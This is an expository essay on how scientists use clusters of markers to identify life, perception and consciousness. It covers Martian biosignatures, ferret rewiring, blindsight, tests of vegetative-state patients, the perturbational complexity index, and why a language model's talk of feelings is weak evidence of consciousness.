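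The index doesn't require DNA or proteins, so it is suitable for unfamiliar life. But the threshold of 15 rests on samples from Earth and a single meteorite. In 2024, Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some clusters of atoms that can form in minerals without life have an index above 15. A defender could reply that these clusters are parts of crystals, not free molecules that exist in many identical copies. Hector Zenil and colleagues argued that ordinary measures of data compression separate the samples just as well. The threshold therefore remains a proposal that researchers need to test on many more products of non-living chemistry.

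### Spots in a Martian rock

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into Cheyava Falls, a rock in an ancient river valley on Mars. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in September 2025 that its mudstone contains organic carbon and pale, millimetre-sized spots with dark rims. The spots seem to contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. On Earth, these minerals often form in mud where microbes get energy from reactions between organic matter and iron or sulphate.

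The same minerals can form without life. Sulphate can react with organic matter to make sulphide, but this normally requires temperatures above about 150°C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Some organic compounds can also react with iron at lower temperatures. Nobody knows how often such reactions would produce spots like these in cold Martian mud. Experiments could help, but natural mud without microbes is hard to find on Earth for comparison.

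NASA calls the spots a *potential biosignature*, meaning they might have a biological origin but scientists need more data. A laboratory on Earth could measure the sample's sulphur isotopes for signs of life, because microbes tend to use the lighter ones. But the sample is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan to bring samples back.

### A gas on a distant planet

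K2-18b is a planet about 124 light years away, with nearly nine times the mass of Earth. When it passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb some wavelengths of the starlight. In April 2025, Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues reported signs of dimethyl sulphide, a related gas, or both, in data from the James Webb Space Telescope. They estimated a concentration of more than ten parts per million, thousands of times higher than on Earth. Most of the dimethyl sulphide in Earth's air comes from marine plankton.

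The signal had a strength of three sigma, which means that if neither gas were present, random noise would produce a signal at least as strong about 0.3% of the time. Scientists usually want five sigma, a chance of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery. Even a five-sigma signal would not rule out other gases that absorb similar wavelengths.

Jake Taylor found that a flat line, with no sign of any gas, fitted the data adequately. Luis Welbanks and colleagues showed that the case for dimethyl sulphide weakened when they considered more molecules. In July 2025, Renyu Hu and colleagues reported further observations with no conclusive sign of the molecule, and its detection remains unconfirmed.

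Even a confirmed detection of dimethyl sulphide on K2-18b would not establish life. Researchers have found the compound in a comet, and chemists have made it by shining ultraviolet light on simple mixtures of gases. Astronomers would need to know how much of it such reactions could produce on the planet, which may not have an ocean. For Cheyava Falls, by contrast, scientists have good evidence of the spots and disagree mainly about their cause.

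### Consciousness without a definition

Scientists can do this work without agreeing on a definition of life because they agree about many clear cases. Everyone accepts that yeast is alive and quartz is not, so researchers can test a marker on both. They can also study consciousness without an agreed definition, starting with cases such as the same patient awake and under deep anaesthesia. But to find out how often a marker occurs without consciousness, they also need a wide range of things that clearly lack consciousness, and people disagree about insects and computers much more than about quartz.

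The problem of a single lineage also arises for consciousness. Every creature that is uncontroversially conscious is an animal with neurons, a metabolism and a body to maintain. Some of these features may be essential to consciousness, and others may just be inherited. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness may have evolved separately in their ancestors and ours, which would give researchers two partly independent examples. But octopuses and humans both have neurons and living cells, so comparing them could not show whether consciousness requires either.

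## Perception as a test case for mental kinds

A street lamp with a light sensor switches itself on at dusk, but hardly anyone would say that it sees the dark. If perception is a kind, perceivers must have something that the lamp lacks. Philosophers and psychologists have made more progress on identifying what that is than on consciousness, partly because they can find out what an animal perceives without first deciding what, if anything, it feels.

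### Seeing a tilted plate as round

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge wanted to distinguish perception from the "mere" sensory registration of information, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. For Burge, the difference lies in *perceptual constancies*, capacities to pick out the same feature of the world as sensory stimulation changes. Buccella (2020) writes in *Perceptual constancy* that these capacities let perceivers "latch onto what's unchanging in the world".

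Suppose you hold up a round plate and tilt it 60 degrees away from you. Its image on your retina is now an ellipse, about half as high as it is wide:

image height ÷ image width ≈ cos 60° = 0.5

An oval dish with those proportions, held upright, would cast almost the same image. You can nevertheless see which is which, because there are other clues to the tilt, such as shading and the slightly different views from your two eyes. Dividing the image's proportions by the cosine of the tilt gives the true proportions:

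- plate, tilted 60°: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so it is round
- dish, not tilted: 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5, so it is oval

The brain may not literally do this division, but it has to combine the image with the tilt in some way that gives the same results. The street lamp does nothing similar. Its sensor responds to the amount of light that reaches it, so a leaf stuck to the sensor has the same effect as nightfall.

Philosophers dispute whether someone looking at a tilted round coin sees an ellipse as well as a circle. Experiments by Morales, Bax and Firestone (2020) suggested that a tilted round coin interferes with the perception of an oval one seen face-on, as if people saw both shapes. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, is not convinced. Even professional artists take longer to report the apparent shape than the real one, so people may work out the ellipse after perceiving the circle.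 Burge's proposal requires only that people perceive the circle.

A harder problem for Burge is that engineers can build constancies into simple devices. A phone camera adjusts its colours so that a white shirt looks white under a yellow bulb, but few people think the phone perceives the shirt. Burge also requires that a perception belong to the individual and not merely to some system inside it, a requirement Phillips and Block discuss in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. This may exclude the phone, but only if we can say what makes something an individual with perceptions of its own.

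### Adaptation, rivalry and pop-out

Burge treats constancies as part of what perception is. Block uses a different set of markers, because he wants to separate perceiving from thinking rather than from mere reaction. His main ones include:

- *Adaptation*. If you watch a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rocks beside it, they seem to drift upwards. Thinking hard about a waterfall has no such effect.
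- *Rivalry*. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, most people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. They have no trouble thinking about both at once.
- *Pop-out*. A lone red flower is easy to spot among blue ones, as Firestone and Phillips point out in a review of the book. The only prime number on a page of figures does not stand out in this way.

These markers help with doubtful cases, such as whether we see that something is a face or see only lines and colours and then judge that they make up a face. After people stare at a face with squashed features, an ordinary face looks stretched for a while. This suggests that faces are among the things we perceive, although a critic could say that people have adapted only to the shapes.

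Block treats his markers as evidence of perception rather than as its definition. He starts with cases that everyone would classify the same way, looks for scientific indicators that fit them, uses these to sort the unclear cases, and only then asks what perception is. Doctors followed a similar procedure in getting from jaundice to the hepatitis viruses. Block suggests that adaptation, rivalry and pop-out have more to do with perception's function than with its underlying nature. He argues that perception by nature doesn't require concepts and is *iconic*, meaning roughly that it represents things as a picture does rather than as a sentence does.

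This method is circular, since we trust each indicator because it agrees with the others. Block considers the circularity harmless as long as the indicators agree about the clearest cases and never classify anything as both perception and thought. That is reasonable, but indicators that agree about human vision may not work elsewhere. Block relies almost entirely on studies of vision and is less certain about robots. In *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, Firestone and Phillips list as an open question whether his indicators apply to other animals, artificial systems or the other senses.

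Some laws of perception do apply to several senses. One is Stevens's power law, which relates the perceived strength P of a stimulus to its physical intensity I:

P = kIᵃ

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the type of stimulus. Stevens found an exponent of about 0.33 for brightness and 3.5 for electric shock. Doubling the intensity of a light therefore makes it look only about 26% brighter, while doubling an electric current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. According to Block, the law also covers loudness, warmth, cold, vibration and the heaviness of lifted weights. Eyes, ears and skin work in very different ways, so the law's range is some evidence that generalisations about perception hold across different mechanisms.

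### Rewired ferrets

The best-known experiments on whether a different part of the brain can support vision come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) removed the normal input to newborn ferrets' auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The researchers later showed the animals striped patterns and recorded activity in the auditory cortex.

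In a normal visual cortex, the cells that prefer lines at different angles lie around central points, like the vanes of a toy pinwheel. The rewired cortex had a cruder version of this map:

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How selective cells are for angle | Sharply | Equally sharply | No visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
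| Clusters of cells with long-range links to one site | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The samples were small. The pinwheel figures, for example, come from four rewired ferrets and three normal ones.

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design of a companion experiment, which tested whether the animals could use these signals. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferret to go left when a light stimulated the normal side and right when it heard a sound. Then they presented a light to the rewired side. If the signal had seemed like a sound, the ferret should have gone right, but it went left. Ferrets could also distinguish stripes of different widths through the rewired pathway, though their vision was less sharp than through the normal one.

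Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual. The result shows only that they treated the new signal more like a light than like a sound, which they might have done without experiencing anything.

Supporters of multiple realisation say that vision in these ferrets has two realisers, one in the visual cortex and one in the auditory cortex. Shapiro disputed this in 2008, in an argument which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The rewired ferrets saw less well than the controls, so they are not an example if different realisers must produce exactly the same ability. If similar abilities are enough, the brains must still differ in more than whatever makes the vision worse to count as different realisers. Shapiro thought they did not, and wrote that the differences between the brains "explain nothing more than differences in ferret visual properties".

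One finding does not quite fit this reply. Cells in the rewired cortex were as selective as normal ones even though the map was less orderly, and Sharma and colleagues inferred that selectivity and the order of the map are independent. So at least one difference in the brain left an important part of visual processing unchanged. But selectivity is a property of cells, not an ability of the ferret, and nobody has shown that any of the ferret's abilities were equally unaffected by the rewiring.

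The last row of the table supports Shapiro in another way. The ferrets' auditory cortex had developed about as many clusters of connections as a visual cortex has, three times the usual number for an auditory cortex. To some extent, the ferrets had grown a second, cruder visual cortex in an unusual place, and a change of location alone does not create a new way of realising vision.

Two later papers draw stronger conclusions. Maimon and Hemmo (2020), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, argue that the brain's capacity to adapt comes from mechanisms it already has, and that this strengthens the identity theory. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that the cortex cannot take on arbitrary functions, even early in life. The ferrets' coarse map is consistent with such limits. However, the failure of one supposed example only weakly supports the identity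 theory, because vision might have other realisers that rewiring a ferret could not produce.

### A camera and the skin

In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a device that turned camera images into patterns of vibration on the skin. A blind person steered a television camera while sitting in a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the image. With training, people could recognise a telephone, a cup or a chair, judge which of several objects was nearest, and tell faces apart. At first they noticed the tickling on their backs. After practice they located objects in front of the camera, but only if they had controlled the camera themselves.

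A later device uses electrodes on the tongue. When US regulators allowed its sale in 2015, they reported that 69% of the 74 people who had completed a year's training passed a test of object recognition.

These users seem to meet Burge's standard for perception. The pattern on the skin changes as the camera approaches a cup or moves around it, yet they recognise it as the same cup. It is less clear whether they see the cup. The device responds to light and gives information about distant shapes, as eyes do, but it doesn't convey colour, and its signals travel along touch nerves.

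Shapiro's reply to the ferret experiments applies here too. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the chair has only 400 points, so users naturally perceive less detail than sighted people. A fairer comparison would be with a sighted person who looks at the same 400-point image on a screen. If both recognised objects equally well, they would have the same ability, although one used light-sensitive cells and the other touch receptors. That would be a better example of multiple realisation than the ferrets, at least for the early stages of perception. It would not show whether the two people's experiences were alike.

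### Blindsight

Unlike ferrets, people can tell researchers what they see, but their reports sometimes conflict with what they do. In *blindsight*, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they say they do not see. The patient known as GY lost nearly all of this area on the left side of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight. He said he could see nothing to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. But when researchers make him guess which way something on that side is moving, he is right almost every time in some conditions. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O without reporting that he saw either.

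Most researchers regard blindsight as perception without awareness. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision, but it is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they don't report it as seeing.

His argument depends on the difference between the questions "Did you see a flash?" and "Was the flash in the first interval or the second?" Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flash raises activity in the visual system by 1.5 units on average, and that the activity varies randomly with a standard deviation of one unit. A very cautious patient might say "yes" only if the activity is at least three units above its average level without a flash. He would report about 7% of the flashes. He could answer the second question by picking the interval with more activity, and he would be right about 86% of the time.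 He would seem to have perception without awareness, although both answers came from the same signal.

There is evidence that GY is this cautious. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that he had a strong bias towards answering "no" on his blind side. For moving stimuli, this bias fully explained the gap between his yes-or-no answers and his choices between intervals. For stationary stimuli, he was better at choosing between intervals than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even allowing for this bias. Phillips suggests this is because his threshold for answering "yes" varied from trial to trial.

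Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* by citing an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker stimuli on his normal side so that he performed equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the normal side and 3% on the blind side, whereas a generally cautious person should have been cautious on both. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side, though his bets there were a poorer guide to whether he was right.

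Phillips points out that equal performance does not require equal vision. A colour-blind driver can identify a red traffic light by the lamp's position, and someone who cannot recognise shapes can identify it by its colour. GY might likewise have had two sorts of experience but been willing to call only one of them seeing. Michel and Lau answer that GY could not have identified what had happened from a vague feeling that something had. They also note that people can learn to use the strange experiences that sensory substitution devices produce, whereas GY, even after years of practice, still could not judge his individual answers well.

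The way researchers ask about awareness also matters. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) let a patient called GR rate her experience on a graded scale instead of answering yes or no, and concluded that she had degraded conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports that blindsight seems to disappear in studies that use such scales. But in another study that Michel and Lau discuss, a patient reported awareness on more than half of the trials while doing no better than chance on four of five tasks.

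Phillips's explanation is probably right for some patients and some stimuli, and Michel and Lau accept that blindsight patients are sometimes aware of fast movement. The dispute is mainly about the remaining cases, such as GY's responses to faint, stationary patterns. Both sides agree that he can distinguish these patterns but disagree about whether he experiences them, so more evidence of how well he distinguishes them would not settle the dispute.

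The same gap appears in people with undamaged brains. In experiments by Victor Lamme's group in Amsterdam, people saw a ring of eight rectangles for a second, then a blank screen, then a second ring in which one rectangle might have turned. A line showed them which rectangle to compare. They could keep track of about four rectangles if the line appeared with the second ring, and six or seven if it appeared during the blank. Block thinks this clearly shows that perception holds more information than thought can use. Lamme believes that people consciously see how all the rectangles are tilted, while his critics think they consciously see only a ring of rectangles and retrieve the tilt from unconscious memory when the line appears. Block admits that the debate over what people consciously see has more or less reached an impasse.

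## Inferring consciousness from markers

GY can tell researchers that he sees nothing, but some people with severe brain injuries never speak, gesture or respond to a request, even though they open their eyes in the morning and close them at night. Doctors call this the *vegetative state* or *unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*. They traditionally assumed that these patients had no experiences, but couldn't check by asking them. To test the assumption, researchers need a marker of consciousness that doesn't require speech or movement, and a reason to trust it.

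### The natural-kind strategy

Shea and Bayne (2010), in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, proposed a way to find such markers. Other researchers had looked for hidden versions of familiar ones, such as reports and voluntary actions. That is no help with a patient who can no longer report or choose anything, even privately. Shea and Bayne suggested treating consciousness as a natural kind instead, and studying it as medical researchers had studied hepatitis. The strategy has five steps:

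1. Start with people who can report, and compare what they are aware of with what they are not.
2. Collect other markers that change along with their reports.
3. Check whether the markers form a cluster. They should occur together more often than chance would produce, and finding some of them should give us reason to expect the rest.
4. Look for whatever explains the cluster.
5. Use the markers on those who can't report, and revise them if they stop agreeing.

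One possible marker is a form of learning. If a puff of air hits your eye while a tone is still sounding, you will learn to blink at the tone, whether or not you notice the connection. This is *delay conditioning*. In *trace conditioning*, the puff comes shortly after the tone has stopped, and people seem to learn only if they have noticed that the puff follows the tone. Trace conditioning in a patient would therefore suggest that she was aware of the connection, while being able to learn only by delay conditioning would be some evidence that she was not.

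McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, describes a cluster of abilities that researchers might look for in animals. When people are aware of a stimulus, they can override their automatic response to it, combine some kinds of information from different senses, and quickly notice when a learned pattern no longer holds. One explanation is that the brain has a distinct way of processing information that makes all these abilities possible and also feels like something. Psychologists can switch the abilities off by *masking* a picture, which means flashing another one straight after it so that people report not seeing the first. If fish had some of the same abilities and masking removed them too, McKilliam thinks this would be compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that gives us experiences.

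A cluster of markers can also correct people's reports, as a thermometer can correct our sense of touch. In people who say they have mental images, imagining a picture affects which of two rival pictures they see first, and imagining something bright or dark affects the size of their pupils. Frightening stories also disturb them more than they disturb people who report no imagery. McKilliam suggests that if someone claims vivid imagery but shows none of these effects, the best explanation may be that the claim is mistaken.

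In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues proposed an order for extending the markers to new groups. Researchers would start with healthy adults, then move to "neighbouring" groups, such as sedated people, patients with brain injuries, infants and our close animal relatives. Only later would they try the markers on AI systems or on *organoids*, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Results from each group would change how much researchers trust a marker, even in groups they had already studied.

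The markers will sometimes conflict. A patient might be able to imagine things on request, while her brain shows no sign that she follows the plot of a film. Either the first result is a false positive or the second is a false negative. Bayne and colleagues recommend asking which error is more likely, given how each test performs in similar patients. It is also unclear which groups are neighbours, because a newborn baby is closer to us than an adult octopus by descent, but perhaps not by what it can do.

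### Starting from animals or from theories

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has used markers more directly. In 2021, he led a review for the UK government of whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient, meaning that they can have feelings such as pain. His team used eight criteria, such as whether an animal has pain receptors, tends its wounds, and seeks out a painkiller when injured. They were confident that octopuses met seven criteria, which they described as very strong evidence of sentience, and that true crabs met five, which they described as strong evidence. Parliament then included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The natural-kind strategy requires an explanation of why the criteria occur together, but the team did not need one because the government wanted to know which animals to protect.

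Birch also supports the natural-kind strategy, but would apply it to animals from the start. *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (Brown, Paul and Birch, 2024) points out that researchers can try many tests on many species at different ages, which makes it much easier to see which markers cluster. Besides trace conditioning, the paper lists signs that an animal weighs its feelings against other information, imagines possible actions, monitors its own knowledge, or dreams. One possible sign of dreaming is that sleeping octopuses change the patterns on their skin.

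Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) replied in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they had never meant to leave animals until last, but that tests still have to begin with people. Researchers associate rapid eye movements in sleep with dreaming only because people have woken up and described their dreams. This is a good reason to establish each marker in humans first, but it doesn't require researchers to study every kind of brain-injured patient before the first octopus, and Bayne and colleagues don't claim that it does.

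Fazekas, Cleeremans and Overgaard (2024), in *A construct-first approach to consciousness science*, start from the constructs in existing theories instead. Each theory has a central construct, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the brain. Fazekas and colleagues break these constructs down into simpler ones that describe activity in neurons, and find that rival theories share several of them:

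| Theory | Information is conscious when | In simpler terms |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | It is available to many systems in the brain | The signal is strong and stable, and feedback loops spread it widely |
| Local recurrence | Sensory areas exchange signals about it | The signal has intermediate strength and stability, and the loops can stay local |
| Higher-order (one version) | The brain represents its own representation of it | The signal is strong and stable enough for a second network to redescribe it |

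On this approach, researchers would vary the strength, stability and spread of a signal to find out which combinations occur with experience, without asking, at least at first, which theory is right. This makes the theories easier to compare and could suggest an explanation for a cluster of markers. But researchers still need the markers to decide whether someone had an experience.

### Patients who cannot respond

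In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a car accident. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her to spend thirty seconds imagining that she was playing tennis, and then to relax. At other times, they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. The first request increased activity in an area involved in planning movements, and the second in areas involved in navigation. Her responses were indistinguishable from those of 34 healthy volunteers.

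Owen and colleagues wrote that this confirmed "beyond any doubt" that she was conscious. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Shea and Bayne reply that words people don't consciously notice usually affect the brain for less than a second, whereas her activity lasted until she was told to relax. A healthy volunteer also showed no such activity on hearing "The man played tennis". Shea and Bayne conclude that the evidence is fairly strong but not decisive, partly because severe brain damage might alter how long an automatic response lasts.

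In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues asked another patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state six yes-or-no questions about his life. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other, and he answered five of the six correctly. It is hard to see how an automatic response could produce those answers.

The largest study so far suggests that such patients are not rare. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported results from six centres in several countries that used brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp, or both. Of 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. Of 112 patients who did visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) showed such brain activity. The tests therefore miss most people who can follow a command, so a patient who fails may well be conscious. Perhaps these patients tire, fall asleep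 or lose concentration during the test.

A second test doesn't require patients to understand or do anything. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record how the brain's electrical activity changes. They turn the response into a grid of ones and zeros showing which areas became active and when, then compress the grid like a computer file. It compresses easily if the response stays in one place or is much the same everywhere, and less easily if different areas respond in different ways. The compressed size, adjusted for the amount of activity, is the *perturbational complexity index*, or PCI.

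In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the PCI on 150 people who could say, either at the time or on waking, whether they had experienced anything. Those who reported experiences all scored above 0.31, whether they had been awake, dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that makes people look unconscious but often gives them vivid dreams. Those who reported nothing after deep sleep or other anaesthetics all scored below 0.31.

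Casarotto and colleagues had chosen the cutoff to fit these same people, so its lack of errors doesn't show how well it works on others. They then tried it on 38 patients in a *minimally conscious state*, who show slight but clear signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The test identified 36 of them, so it missed about 5%. Of 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine (21%) also scored above the cutoff. These nine could be patients whose consciousness doctors had missed, or false positives. Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate in such patients without a group of them known to be unconscious.

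Researchers can partly check markers of consciousness by seeing which patients recover. In 2025, Jan Claassen's group in New York reported testing 226 patients with recent brain injuries for hidden responses to commands and for *sleep spindles*, short bursts of brain activity typical of normal sleep. Of the patients with both, 76% showed signs of consciousness by the time they left hospital, compared with 29% of those with neither. The two markers are therefore useful for predicting recovery, but a patient who later recovers may not have been conscious when tested.

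### How much a marker should change our minds

Suppose that a marker occurs in 90% of conscious systems and 30% of non-conscious ones, and that we initially give some system a 10% chance of being conscious. (These numbers are invented.) We can picture 1,000 such systems, of which 100 are conscious and 900 are not. The table shows how many have each marker or pair of markers:

| What we find | Conscious systems | Non-conscious systems | Chance of consciousness |
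|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One marker | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Two independent markers | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| Two redundant markers | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| A marker that imitation guarantees | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Finding one marker rules out most of the non-conscious systems but few of the conscious ones. Of the 360 systems that remain, 90 are conscious, so the chance that a system with the marker is conscious rises to 25%. A second, independent marker occurs in 90% of the remaining conscious systems and 30% of the remaining non-conscious ones. That leaves 81 of each, so the chance rises to 50%.

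Two markers are redundant if anything that has one also has the other. For example, a patient who can imagine tennis on request can probably also imagine swimming. If she passes both tests, we learn little from the second. Ten redundant markers would still leave the chance at 25%.

Markers can be independent in the relevant sense and still occur together, as the natural-kind strategy requires. The markers in this example occur together because both are more common in conscious systems. They are independent in the sense that, *among* conscious systems, those with the first marker are no more likely to have the second, and the same is true among non-conscious systems. Markers can also occur together because of something other than consciousness, such as being awake, and then they are partly redundant.

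The last row of the table is about systems that imitate people. People often talk about their feelings, so a language model that learns from human writing will learn to do so too. If it would produce the same words whether or not it was conscious, the chance that it is conscious stays at 10%. This is an extreme assumption, since some features of a model's behaviour may not come from imitation. But it explains why *Babies, bees and bots*, Bayne's article in The Transmitter, can describe intelligent speech as one of the most trustworthy markers in humans while noting that few people take it as evidence of consciousness in ChatGPT or Claude.

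One proposed solution, which Bayne and colleagues list among their examples, is to "box" an AI system so that it cannot learn about consciousness from people, and see whether it starts using concepts of inner experience on its own. If it did, imitation would not explain its use of them. But people refer to their experiences in almost everything they write, including novels, recipes and hotel reviews, so a language model trained without such text might not learn much language.

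### Where people draw the line

The natural-kind strategy begins with reports, so errors in reports could affect every later step. People differ in how clear an experience must be before they will say they saw something. Suppose a volunteer has some experience of 60 out of 100 faint flashes but reports only the clearest 40. Researchers will then classify the other 60 flashes as unseen, although she experienced 20 of them. A third of the brain responses they attribute to unconscious processing will therefore be responses to flashes she experienced.

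Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) argued that this problem threatens brain measures of consciousness as well as reports. They ran simulations, and experiments that used penalties and altered instructions to shift people's criteria. They concluded that the problem also affects graded scales, on which people choose between answers such as "no experience", "a brief glimpse" and "a clear experience".

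Sandberg and Overgaard, in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* (2025), replied that researchers already knew about these limits, that the experiments' shifts in people's criteria were too extreme to represent normal studies, and that Fahrenfort and colleagues had neglected earlier work. One of the journal's two reviewers considered this reply well supported, while the other thought it had mistaken the simulations' assumptions for the study's main findings.

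The first reviewer also suggested that a change in criterion matters most at the border between "no experience" and "a brief glimpse", and may matter less if researchers compare clear experiences with vague ones. The problem is also smaller for markers such as the PCI, whose calibration depends on much larger differences. A cautious person may not mention a faint flash, but is unlikely to wake from a vivid dream and report no experience. Fahrenfort and colleagues' objection is therefore more serious for claims about unconscious perception than for tests of whether a patient is conscious at all.

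### Experience or information processing?

Masking a picture stops people from reporting it, but it also makes them worse at naming it, remembering it and acting on it. If their brains respond differently to masked and unmasked pictures, the difference could be due to experience or to how much information the brain has extracted. Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hakwan Lau and colleagues argued in 2026 that many supposed markers of consciousness mainly track information processing. According to Neuroscience News' *Can Neuroscience Measure True AI Consciousness?*, they claim that current methods may be unable to show whether animals, fetuses or AI systems are conscious, but they do not deny that these are conscious.

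One proposal is to study conditions such as blindsight. If a marker is present whenever a patient can identify a stimulus, even when he denies seeing it, the marker probably tracks information processing rather than experience. It is a better candidate for a marker of consciousness if it is present only when he reports seeing the stimulus. However, such patients are rare, and researchers disagree about whether they lack experience of the stimuli they deny seeing.

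Brown and colleagues suggest that the PCI might have a similar problem, because it could be tracking functional states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness, which might occur with or without experience. However, dreamers have high scores although they are asleep, and so do people under ketamine, although they do not respond to the outside world. The PCI therefore does not simply measure wakefulness or responsiveness. But these cases do not fully answer Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, because a dreaming brain is also processing more complex information than one in dreamless sleep.

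A more radical critic could say that no such study can separate experience from access to it. Suppose people have some experiences that they cannot report, remember or use. Researchers would initially class these as unconscious, and the markers they found would be markers of access. Shea and Bayne can reply that this classification is open to revision. If a supposedly unconscious state had every other marker in the cluster, researchers might decide that the person had been conscious but unable to say so. This reply works only if enough of the other markers do not depend on access, but most of McKilliam's examples are things that people do with information.

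### Can markers do without a theory?

A marker that works in adults may not work in other groups. When a different note follows several identical ones, as in AAAB, the brain responds in a way that resembles surprise, even in unconscious people. After many repetitions of AAAB, AAAA becomes unexpected, but adults seem to show a brain response to it only when they are conscious. Researchers have found this response, called the *global effect*, in three-month-old babies, newborns, and perhaps fetuses at more than 35 weeks.

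Bayne has used these findings as evidence that young infants are conscious, but admits in The Transmitter that an infant's brain might produce the response without consciousness. He thinks the same response in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness. To justify treating infants and AI systems differently, we need some idea of why the marker works when it does. That seems to require a theory of consciousness, and critics might then ask why we don't start with the theory.

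There are too many theories of consciousness. Bayne and Anil Seth counted 22 in a 2022 review that they called selective. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), brought together supporters of five leading theories, who disagreed even about how to identify conscious states. It is also often unclear how to apply a theory outside humans. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of a garden snail, in which information spreads widely through the nervous system and coordinates the animal's behaviour. Supporters of the global workspace theory would have to decide whether this counts as a workspace without any report from the snail about its experience.

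Bayne's solution is to use theories and markers to correct each other. We might use a theory to decide when to trust the global effect, and then change the theory because of what we learn about infants. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, compares this to sailors rebuilding their ship while afloat, using the old beams to support each new one. She notes that researchers have the same difficulty when they study whether animals understand what others are thinking, since nobody knows in advance how this ability would appear in every species.

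In *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, Davoody Beni (2026) objects that McKilliam can't claim to be neutral between theories, because people's existing theories affect which explanation of a cluster they consider best. That seems right, but it only refutes the claim to be neutral. The thermometer's inventors also relied on assumptions about heat, and later replaced many of them.

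Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, thinks researchers should stop looking for one theory that covers every case. He suggests that each of the main theories may have found a good marker of consciousness for a limited range of cases. This is plausible for animals that resemble us. A vet who sees an injured dog limp and whimper does not need a general theory to conclude that it is in pain.

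Inferring consciousness from markers alone is less plausible for machines. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* argues that researchers can generalise from one person to another because they rely on background assumptions that may not be true of other systems. If a hospital patient squeezes the doctor's hand on request, the doctor can assume that she has a human brain and did it in roughly the way other people do. If a robot does the same, the doctor can't assume either, and needs to know which of its differences from humans matter for consciousness. The doctor may not need a complete theory to know that, but a list of markers isn't enough.

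### What to assume at the start

The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in 2024 that scientists should assume that all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs. One of her reasons, as Kaufmann (2024) explains in *All animals are conscious in their own way*, is that researchers keep discovering new markers, and each one can only increase our confidence that an animal is conscious. If that continues, even a roundworm will eventually qualify as conscious, and the apparent progress in identifying which animals are conscious will be an illusion.

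If markers worked like that, they would not be evidence at all. When the presence of a marker makes consciousness more likely, its absence must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose that a marker occurs in 20% of conscious animals and 2% of non-conscious ones, and that we start at 10% again. Finding it raises the chance to about 53%:

20 ÷ (20 + 18) ≈ 0.53

Failing to find it lowers the chance only to about 8%:

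80 ÷ (80 + 882) ≈ 0.08

It can be reasonable to treat a marker's presence as strong evidence of consciousness and its absence as only weak evidence against it. Andrews is right to complain if researchers ignore absence completely, but they should then count it as evidence too rather than give up on markers.

Her proposal would also make markers harder to test, because researchers could no longer use a whole animal species as a case without consciousness. Bayne and colleagues also doubt that many people would want to assume consciousness in *Placozoa*, which are flat sea creatures a few millimetres across with no neurons.

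*Everything and nothing is conscious* (Sebo, 2026) considers several starting assumptions, including that all animals are conscious, that all living things are, and that everything is. Sebo thinks different assumptions suit different purposes. Scientists might believe the evidence favours one hypothesis but work with another because it leads to better experiments. People deciding how to treat animals might reasonably assume that more of them are conscious than either hypothesis implies, because they could cause harm by wrongly treating an animal as not conscious.

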